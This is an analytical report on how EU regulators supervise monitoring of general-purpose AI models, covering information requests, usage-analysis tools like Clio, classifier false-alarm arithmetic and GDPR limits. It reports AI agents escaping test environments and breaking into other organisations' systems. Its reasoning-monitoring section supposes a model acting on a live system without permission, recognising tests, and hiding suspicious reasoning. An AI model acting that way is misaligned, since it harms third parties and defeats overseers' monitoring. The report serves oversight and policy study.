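The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who is well placed to know because his firm represents model developers. The first letters must have gone out before 29 August, the date Mondaq gives, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them. Virkkunen also told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques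 de sécurité*, that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which The Star quotes in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

#### Who received questions about monitoring

The Commission put the total at more than 30 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data. Mondaq says the copyright group alone received more than 30 requests, which is difficult to reconcile with her figures. In either case, a small group of companies received the questions about monitoring.

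Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies received the safety questions or the copyright ones. A Chinese developer that has not signed the Code would still have to answer, because the power to request information comes from the Act.

The safety requests covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described the last topic as "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions are not public, so it is not known whether the AI Office asked about particular methods, such as logging, or asked only for a general description. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the Commission's requests to companies came with guidelines on how to conduct external evaluations, but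 she did not mention equivalent guidelines on monitoring.

#### Whether companies had to answer

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. In other areas of EU law, a simple request differs from a request made by formal decision. Mondaq explains that, for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, a company need not answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers with incorrect or misleading information.

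Mondaq does not apply this distinction to models, and Article 91 does not support doing so. Under that article, a model developer "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with such a request and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer that received one of the August letters therefore had to answer it, despite the title.

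How the Commission will use the power is still somewhat uncertain. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from requests by decision, and that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public. Perhaps the Commission intends to send a formal decision before it fines a company for not replying. That would be a choice about enforcement, and a company would be unwise to ignore the first letter for that reason.

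#### What the answers led to

The companies replied, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing their answers. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and their security and safety practices in response.

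Virkkunen explained the second round to journalists in Lisbon. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. If she is right, more complete reports to the AI Office would not solve the part of the problem that comes from what the companies themselves cannot see.

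The incidents have also raised a dispute about the Act's scope. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that its research exemption places testing outside the AI Office's authority. Hardwareluxx explains that the exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission representative has argued that the Act can still apply if a model escapes from a test environment and this affects the EU market. The lawyers have a serious argument where the escaped model was unreleased, but it does not help a company asked how it monitors a model it already sells. The AI Office's August questions about monitoring would therefore remain valid even if it lost this dispute.

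Information requests are still well short of a penalty. The Star describes them as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and Hardwareluxx reported that the Commission had established no breach and imposed no sanction.

### What the AI Office said about analysing use

The AI Office gave its July 2026 presentation on usage analysis at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a few weeks before the Office's powers took effect. The AI Office and the signatories use the Taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that information about real use and behaviour could complement evaluations done before release.

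Some of the trade press reported this as a new obligation. Digital Magazin wrote that the meeting had made monitoring duties more specific and that testing once no longer meets the Commission's expectations. But the same article says that usage analysis "can" become part of monitoring, which is close to CADE's account and much weaker than the article's opening. A company that only tested before release was already falling short of Measure 3.5, which has contained the firm duty to monitor since the Code was published.

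Digital Magazin also suggests that unexpected use could move a model into a different risk category and so bring additional duties. But the monitoring in Measure 3.5 applies only to models already in the systemic-risk class.

The presentation still matters because signatories now know that the AI Office considers usage data valuable. One that hosts its own model and ignores this data should expect to be asked why. If a company claims that it had never thought of using the data, the Commission can refer to the discussion held the same month. But neither of CADE's summaries suggests that the AI Office told companies which data to keep or for how long.

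### What signatories tell the public

Outsiders get much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company may have good reason to keep its detection methods secret, because an attacker could use a detailed description to evade them.

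Companies also publish their own accounts of their practices. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code. OpenAI released this account two days before the AI Office could begin to enforce the rules.

A company's public claim that it "monitors for misuse" reveals little unless it also explains which products and risks the monitoring covers, whether people or software review the data, and what finding would lead it to reopen its risk assessment. Two companies could both make this claim even if one checks most of its traffic for signs of cyberattacks and the other reads complaints. Comparing signatories by their published frameworks may therefore favor the company with the best-written framework. The AI Office can ask each signatory for the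 missing details.

### Whether soft wording lets developers do little

A sceptic could argue that the arrangement leaves developers free to do very little, because the company decides which methods are appropriate, collects and interprets the evidence, and writes the report. A company that wanted to save money could run a feedback form, commission an occasional survey, search social media now and then, and describe this in language close to the Code's. Each method would appear on the list of examples, and outsiders would not know how little the programme could detect.

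There is evidence for this view. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' self-declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The hesitation of larger developers during the first year suggests that some companies share information only when they have to. Verification also requires staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its figure is best read as one side's estimate, but the concern is reasonable because a few officials cannot examine every major developer's monitoring in depth.

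Although the code's wording is soft, a company that receives an information request must explain its practices. A company that relies on a feedback form and an occasional survey would have to describe them in writing to an authority that can fine it for a misleading or incomplete answer. It would also have to decide what to say about the methods it left out. If the AI Office put similar questions to all of the roughly ten companies, it could compare their answers. If nine analysed usage data for signs of cyberattacks, the tenth would need a good reason for not doing so. The comparison could also show what developers generally accept as best practice.

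The reply is convincing about explanation, but a company can describe a poor monitoring programme fully and truthfully. The AI Office would then have to find the programme so weak that the company has failed to assess its systemic risks under Article 55. It has not publicly made such a finding, and the first company to face one could argue that the Code did not require it to do more.

A company's ignorance of its own incidents is a harder problem. A company that keeps few records can honestly say it knows of few incidents, while one that looks carefully may find many. If the AI Office judged companies by the number of incidents they reported, it would reward those that looked less. It can avoid this by asking how each company would have found out if something had gone wrong, and by testing the answer against incidents the Office already knows about. A company that learned of an intrusion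 by its own model from the victim or a newspaper would have trouble showing that its monitoring was adequate.

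## What developers can see in their own usage data

A company that runs a model on its own servers handles every request and answer, so it can know more than anyone else about how people use the model. But users send millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read. The company needs several steps to turn these messages into evidence about systemic risk, and it can miss a serious case at any step. Most of the public information about these steps comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is describing its own work.

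### From one conversation to the risk assessment

A user who asks a chatbot to look for weaknesses in a hospital's login page might be a consultant hired by the hospital, or a criminal.

The company first logs the exchange, within the limits of data protection law. A log can hold the text or only metadata, such as the time, the account and the tools the model used. Measure 3.5 lists privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis among its examples, and mentions watermarks and other "provenance techniques" as ways to do both. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets the company recognise the output later, for instance in a phishing email. It helps trace text that has left the service but doesn't show what the user asked for.

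Next, a classifier scores the exchange for signs of harm. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts text into categories. Anthropic applies classifiers to users' requests and to Claude's answers, before or after delivery. Measure 5.1 separately lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as a safety mitigation, so one classifier can serve both commitments, but it serves the monitoring commitment only if the company keeps a record. A company that blocks the hospital request and discards the flag protects the hospital without learning how often people try this.

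Flags also supply much of the information needed for another listed method, which tracks breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow from them. The log may show a breach, but it will rarely show whether an incident followed, such as an attack on a hospital.

The company can also group similar conversations. A single request about a login page is ambiguous, but identically worded requests about 200 hospitals from 200 new accounts are much less ambiguous. Investigators then examine the accounts behind a suspicious group. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the first signal may come from the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners or open sources. A developer therefore sometimes finds a case in its own data because outside information pointed to it.

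A person eventually has to read the conversations. The reviewer can compare a consultant's request with the rest of the account's activity, but may still be unable to tell whether the consultant had permission.

Finally, the finding has to reach the people who decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to broaden or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one, based on what monitoring shows. This step is easy to neglect because a case can seem closed once the company has banned the account. Anthropic's public account of its investigations describes stopping the activity, strengthening safeguards and sharing intelligence. Those are sensible responses, but they don't establish whether the model gave the attacker more help than the pre-release assessment had assumed. The Model Report must explain the company's assumptions about how people would use the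 model, so the company could check each confirmed case against them.

### Clio and its successor

The best-documented system for grouping conversations is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built at Anthropic to find patterns in Claude conversations without having staff read them. It works in five stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Ordinary software records simple facts, such as the number of turns. Each answer is a "facet".
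2. Software converts one of the written facets into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to sort the conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.
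5. An analyst explores the results on a map, where colours can show, for example, which clusters are growing or how often Claude refused.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system protects privacy by instructing the models that write facets and summaries to omit private details, dropping clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and using another model to remove any cluster that still contains private information. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters.

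To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe what people use a model for, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise an attack, because a user with bad intentions may disguise the topic, and the artificial conversations were presumably tidier than real ones.

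Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate.

#### The version for finding misuse

Anthropic also runs an enforcement version of Clio to find people who break its rules. This version omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this applies to the research version. The enforcement version protects users' privacy less but is probably more useful for Measure 3.5.

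Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were all being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations showed coordinated abuse. Anthropic also ran Clio in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. This is close to what the Code calls for, since the model had gained a new affordance and Anthropic examined how people used it.

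Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. A Claude model gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. Because the researchers treated the concern score as the truth, the comparison could not reveal a kind of harm that both the Claude model and the classifiers missed.

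#### What changed by 2026

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside research groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it studied, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such tasks for themselves. A developer could use a finding like this to correct the description of expected use in its Model Report.

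The pilot also showed that the method can easily mislead. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and the error is hard to catch because nobody reads the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. The appendix also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Cluster descriptions can overstate harm as well, partly because Claude's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. A signatory that copied such counts into a risk estimate could greatly overstate the risk. Anthropic recommends allowing a "nothing notable" answer, or first selecting the conversations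 with a separate classifier.

Outside experts disagree about how private the results are. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published clusters and failed. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and concluded in *CLIOPATRA* that its layered protections were insufficient. They doubt that the Imperial audit settles the matter.

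*Urania* (2025) describes an alternative with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Roughly, the published result must be almost the same whether or not any one person's data went into it. The method is therefore well suited to describing general use but cannot identify a single dangerous user.

Several other developers have built tools for analysing usage, but Annamalai and colleagues found that the documentation was not detailed enough to test them. So it is hard to know whether Anthropic's methods are typical.

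### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent. Classifiers examine conversations one at a time and so might find single cases, but this is difficult because serious misuse is very rare compared with ordinary use.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 million conversations a month, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier is rather good, catching 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It finds 95 harmful conversations but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing a month's flags takes more than 8,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 60 people.

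The raw number of flags is also nearly useless for measuring the risk. If the harmful conversations doubled to 200, the classifier would raise about 95 more flags. But the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 300 from month to month by chance alone, so the company could miss a doubling of the most serious misuse even if it tracked its flags carefully.

Suppose a second, larger and slower model checks only the flagged conversations, keeping 90% of the real cases and clearing 99% of the false alarms. About 86 real cases and 1,000 false ones remain, which a few people can read, but the company now misses 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of five.

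The 99% figure is too high if the two models make the same mistakes. For example, both may misclassify a security consultant's request as an attack. If the second check clears only 90% of the false alarms, about 10,000 remain.

Counting flags by account can help more. For example, the 100 million conversations might come from 10 million accounts with ten conversations each, with all the harmful ones coming from ten accounts. Suppose the company investigates any account with at least three flags. If false alarms occur at random, only about one innocent account would reach three flags, while all ten harmful accounts almost certainly would.

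False alarms aren't spread randomly across accounts, though, as the flagged Dungeons & Dragons players show. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to security professionals, and the classifier wrongly flags half of their conversations. These accounts would produce only 5% of all false alarms, but about 945 of the 1,000 would reach three flags. The rule also fails if the attackers use each account only once.

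| Arrangement | Harmful cases found | Harmless cases flagged | Share of flagged cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 of 100 conversations | About 100,000 conversations | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | About 86 of 100 conversations | About 1,000 conversations | About 1 in 13 |
| Second check clears 90% of false alarms | About 86 of 100 conversations | About 10,000 conversations | About 1 in 120 |
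| Three-flag rule, random false alarms | 10 of 10 accounts | About 1 account | About 10 in 11 |
| Three-flag rule, with 1,000 security professionals | 10 of 10 accounts | About 950 accounts | About 1 in 100 |
| Three-flag rule, each harmful conversation from a different account | Almost none of 100 accounts | About 1 account | Almost none |

How a developer uses a classifier matters at least as much as the classifier's accuracy. A developer that reports only that its classifier is "95% accurate" leaves out the false-alarm rate, the number of harmful cases in the data, and what happens after the classifier flags something.

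### What threat reports count

The cases that remain after this process sometimes appear in threat reports, where developers describe misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using Claude's answers without permission to train another model). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on "virtual targeting". The cases involve accounts that OpenAI had banned, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).

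These reports are collections of selected cases, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". If next year's report has twice as many cyber cases, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators or gained more users.

A larger set of cases has a similar weakness, because it includes only people Anthropic caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. If malware is easier to recognise than other preparation for an attack, the share among all attackers will be lower.

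Reports of no misuse also need careful interpretation. In the cyber cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred models that were easier to use, or Anthropic may have missed some attackers.

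Threat reports are better evidence of what a model can do than flag counts are. A single well-documented intrusion is enough to show that a capability exists outside the laboratory. Anthropic's investigators also try to estimate "uplift", meaning how much faster, wider or deeper AI made an operation. For a signatory deciding whether a model has reached a higher risk tier, one such case could matter more than a year of flag counts. However, the uplift estimate is the developer's own, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

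Anthropic's seven areas do not include loss of control, which is understandable because a threat report covers people who misuse a model. A signatory therefore needs a different source for that risk.

### Reading the model's reasoning

One example in Measure 3.5 is monitoring hidden chains of thought (the reasoning many models write out before they answer) in models whose parameters are not publicly available. Generally, only the developer can do this at scale, although independent external evaluators are also entitled to see the chains of thought if the duty to give them access applies.

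A model's reasoning can reveal propensities that its answers may not. In the hospital case, the answer might be ordinary testing code, while the reasoning might show that the model had noticed it was working on a live system without permission and had gone ahead because it expected the user to approve. On another task, the reasoning might show a model working out that it was probably being tested. Both would be relevant to loss of control, and a classifier that looks only for harmful requests could miss them.

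A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Measure 5.1 of the Code mentions "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as an undesirable tendency that filtering the training data might reduce. The reasoning can also become harder for people to follow. Measure 7.5 gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that the Model Report should describe, because it affects how well safeguards work.

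If the developer trains the model on examples of bad behaviour it finds, later instances may be harder to identify. Measure 7.3 gives this as an example of a safeguard's limitation. A developer that trained the model to stop producing suspicious reasoning might remove the warning signs without changing the behaviour. It would be safer to keep some of the monitoring separate from training, and to compare the reasoning with records of the model's tool use.

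Suspicious reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but innocent reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Developers have to use software to read most of the text, so the calculation about false alarms applies here too.

### What the logs leave out

All of this depends on the developer having the data, and for downloaded copies of an open-weight model it has none.

A cloud company may also host a model and sell access to it. If the logs are on the cloud company's servers, the developer sees only what the contract allows. One of the chapter's recitals anticipates agreements with licensees and other businesses to share information relevant to risk, and such an agreement could give the developer counts of flags or details of serious cases. Clio also exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude without authorisation. Reselling makes many users look like one customer,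 which undermines any rule based on accounts.

Some customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't keep their data. Anthropic leaves trusted organisations with such agreements out of Clio, even when looking for misuse. The 2026 pilot used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, and its sample from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, came only from consumers who had let the company use their data to improve its models. Studies like these describe consumers and may reveal little about businesses that let a model work for hours with access to their internal systems, where some of the more serious risks may arise.

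An attacker can also use a legitimate customer's account. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen API key, the password-like code that identifies a paying customer's software, for roughly three weeks. The account's earlier activity would have looked reassuring because it came from the legitimate customer.

Grouping can uncover misuse split across many accounts with one developer, but it fails when the misuse is split across developers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat actors may use different AI models at different points in an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for generating videos, apparently for use with other models. In such cases, each developer might see only a part of the operation that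 looks harmless.

The most basic gap in usage data is that a log ends when the conversation does. The developer can see that a user asked for a phishing email and received one, but not whether anyone sent it or whether a victim lost money. It also can't easily see slower effects on a user's health or beliefs. The Code calls for information about a model's effects as well as its capabilities, and usage data shows capabilities much better than effects.

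### Who checks the developer's figures

The objection that developers evaluate themselves is particularly strong for usage data, because the developer decides what counts as harmful and sets the classifier's threshold. Anthropic tested its classifiers against answers from a Claude model, which it treated as correct.

The main reply is that the AI Office can ask for the evidence. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep a detailed description of its safety mitigations, including any classifiers it uses as safeguards, for at least ten years after the model's release. The European Commission has said that for signatories it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. For usage data, the most useful questions would be fairly specific:

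- What share of the traffic does the company screen, for each product and type of customer?
- How many conversations did it flag, how many did a person review, and how many turned out to be harmful?
- What share of known harmful conversations does the system catch when someone plants them as a test?
- Which findings changed the risk assessment?

The AI Office will learn less by asking a company about real use if the company has not kept the underlying conversations, which Measure 10.1 doesn't require it to do. A Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results for themselves, but the Code has no similar rule for samples of real use. By default, the AI Office will therefore see real use through the company's summaries.

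Anthropic's pilot suggests a way for outsiders to learn more from usage data without the company handing over private conversations. Outside researchers wrote their own questions, the company ran them on its data, and the researchers were free to publish inconvenient results. The AI Office could ask a signatory to answer its questions in the same way. The Office would still depend on the company to draw the sample and on the company's model to read it, so it would be wise to have outsiders plant some of the test conversations.

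## Data protection limits on reading usage data

A developer with European users may generally screen users' chats for signs of serious harm, but it would struggle to justify storing every chat in full for years in case one later proves relevant. The main limits come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, and the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, cannot override it.

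Regulators have published little specifically about this kind of monitoring. In mid-2026 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree common positions, were still preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The closest existing guidance covers AI training and online platforms that search for illegal content.

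### Whether a chat is personal data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A chat stored with an account name clearly qualifies. Removing the name may not change this, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, towns and illnesses, and a few such details can identify someone.

A chat may also contain personal data about people who have never used the service. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* notes that a search query can relate both to the person searching and to a person named in it. Likewise, when a user asks a chatbot whether a neighbour's purchases look suspicious, the developer's log then contains personal data about the neighbour.

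Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but the standard for anonymity is high. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 set three criteria, which Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* summarises: no record has a combination of details unique to one person, nobody can reasonably link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further assessment. A table showing how many thousands of accounts asked about each broad topic might pass, but the developer's software has to read the original chats to produce it, and reading them needs its own legal basis.

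### Who is responsible for API traffic

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a developer's API, the bank is normally the controller and the developer its processor.

Safety monitoring doesn't fit this arrangement well, because the developer uses the data to find out whether its model is dangerous, not to provide answers for the bank's customers. Since the developer chooses that purpose, it is probably a controller for the monitoring and needs its own legal basis. It also needs a contract that permits the monitoring, and the bank must be entitled to pass on its customers' data.

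Calling the data anonymous may not avoid this. Software contracts often let a supplier use "anonymised" customer data to improve its own products. But under the EDPB's draft, as Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains, whether data is personal for a processor depends on whether the controller can identify people from it. If the bank can still identify its customers, the data remains personal for the developer, even if the developer could not identify anyone. *Privacy Corner* says this reasoning is hard to follow, since an independent company could treat the same data as anonymous. The EDPB may still change the draft.

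#### Zero-retention contracts

A zero-retention contract forbids the developer to store a customer's prompts or answers. The GDPR reinforces this by requiring a processor to follow its customer's documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires the processor to keep it. A developer that secretly kept the prompts for safety monitoring would breach its contract and probably the GDPR.

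Screening requests in transit counts as processing personal data even if the developer stores nothing, so the contract should expressly permit it. The contract can also let the developer keep a risk score, or keep the text of a request that its software flags as a possible attack. A signatory has good reason to negotiate these exceptions before it agrees to the contract.

If the AI Act required developers to keep logs, the legal exception would apply and they could keep them despite the customer's instructions. The choice of legal basis also depends mainly on whether the Act requires this.

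### Whether the AI Act supplies a legal obligation

Two of the six legal bases in the GDPR are realistic for safety monitoring. The processing must be necessary either to comply with a legal obligation or for the developer's legitimate interests. Consent would not work well because an attacker could refuse it.

The choice of legal basis affects users' rights. Someone whose data a company processes for its legitimate interests can object, and the company must then stop or show compelling grounds for continuing. Users have no right to object when the company processes their data to meet a legal obligation, and they cannot insist that it erase data the law requires it to keep.

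#### The argument for a legal obligation

A developer can hardly meet its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act without looking at how people use its model. The GDPR does not require a separate law for each processing operation, so Article 55 does not have to mention chat logs to provide a legal basis for processing them.

The EDPB's guidelines on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, give this argument some support. Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms open to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Interplay Between the DSA and the GDPR* reports that, under the final guidelines of 17 September 2026, platforms may be able to use this duty to support the legal-obligation basis if they can show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. Article 28 is about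 as open-ended as Article 55, so a developer could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

#### The argument against

A law that serves as a legal basis must determine the purpose of the processing, and people should be able to foresee how it will affect them. Few users would foresee that a duty to "mitigate" systemic risks lets a company keep their conversations. The AI Act also requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The legislature could have included a similar rule for general-purpose models but did not.

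Recital 63 adds that the Act should not be understood as a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically provides otherwise. The recital is mainly about high-risk systems, but this sentence refers to the whole Act.

The Code cannot fill the gap, because a company cannot create a legal obligation for itself by making a voluntary promise.

Hunton reports that, in the EDPB's view, Article 28's general duty to protect children does not by itself justify platforms permanently storing a user's estimated age. By the same reasoning, a general duty to manage risk is unlikely to justify keeping everyone's conversations.

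#### A division between searching and recording

The case for relying on legal obligation as the basis for processing personal data is much stronger when a developer documents a serious incident it already knows about than when it screens all chats, because Article 55 of the AI Act expressly requires it to document relevant information about such incidents. The most defensible approach is therefore to rely on legitimate interests when searching for dangerous use, and on legal obligation when documenting and reporting a serious incident.

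The EDPB made a similar distinction for platforms. Mondaq's *Interplay Between The Digital Service Act (DSA) And General Data Protection Regulation* reports that the draft guidelines give legitimate interests as the legal basis for voluntary searches for illegal content, and legal obligation as the basis for searches that EU law requires. According to the EDPB's summary of consultation comments (2026), respondents welcomed the confirmation that legitimate interests can cover voluntary searches. The comparison is imperfect because much of what a safety team looks for, such as questions about pathogens, is legal.

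### Whether the developer's interest is strong enough

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out three conditions that a developer must meet to rely on legitimate interests. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not take precedence.

A legitimate interest should be easy to establish. Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB's main opinion on AI models, includes detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection in an information system among its examples of possible legitimate interests. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) requested the opinion and still uses it to guide companies, according to Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026). The DPC's views matter because it leads GDPR supervision of many large technology companies with European headquarters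 in Ireland.

A developer should still describe its interest carefully. In a 2023 judgment on Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that sharing information with police to prevent and detect crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a private company whose business is something else. Preventing the use of its own product in an attack is much closer to a developer's business than general crime-fighting is. A recital in the GDPR also accepts that a company may report a particular threat to the authorities, so a developer should still be able to report a specific case despite the judgment.

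Necessity depends on whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. Anonymous statistics are less intrusive but cannot identify an account whose user is planning an attack. The developer can therefore show that it needs to screen individual chats for some risks, but it is harder to show that it needs to store all of them.

The third condition depends partly on what users reasonably expect. People may expect a company to check for abuse, but many also use chatbots to discuss things they would not tell a friend. A&O Shearman's *Irish Supervisory Authority DPC Publishes AI Insights Report* (2026) notes that the DPC applies a very high threshold to training AI on private messages. Screening is arguably less intrusive than training because the text does not become part of a model, but it can affect users more directly if an employee reads the chat or the company closes the account.

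Closing accounts automatically may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a tool needed for work could be significant enough, though losing a recreational chatbot may not be. A&O Shearman reports that, in the DPC's view, having a person trigger the process or offering an appeal does not by itself ensure compliance. It is safer to have a trained reviewer look at the evidence before the company imposes a serious penalty.

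### Health, political and criminal-offence data

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, political opinions, religion or similar characteristics. To process such data, a developer needs both an ordinary legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions, which does not include legitimate interests.

Sensitive data is probably the weakest point in the legal case for monitoring. Among millions of chats, many will mention a diagnosis or a vote. In the Meta judgment, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. A user's explicit consent could lift the ban for their own data, but not for data about a sick relative they mention. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but it requires a law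 with specific safeguards, and Article 55 of the AI Act contains none.

The developer's best reply is that it does not seek this data. The Court has treated search engines more leniently, applying the prohibition within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the EDPB adapts that approach to sensitive data that web scrapers collect by accident. But Hunton reports that the EDPB confines it to limited cases of incidental and residual collection and rejects any general exemption.

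That approach might cover a tool that searches for weapons queries and incidentally processes a remark about religion. It would not cover a tool that searches for signs of suicidal thoughts, because that tool is designed to find health information. Developers that monitor a risk to public mental health, which the Code encourages them to consider, therefore face the greatest legal uncertainty.

Under a separate rule, a company may process data on criminal offences only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law permits this with appropriate safeguards. A reviewer's note that a user "is planning an attack" may well count as such data, even though a question about explosives is not in itself evidence of a crime. National laws differ on what a company may record to protect itself, so a developer needs advice for each country. In every country, its reviewers should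 record what the user asked and avoid unsupported conclusions about guilt.

### When chats include messages between people

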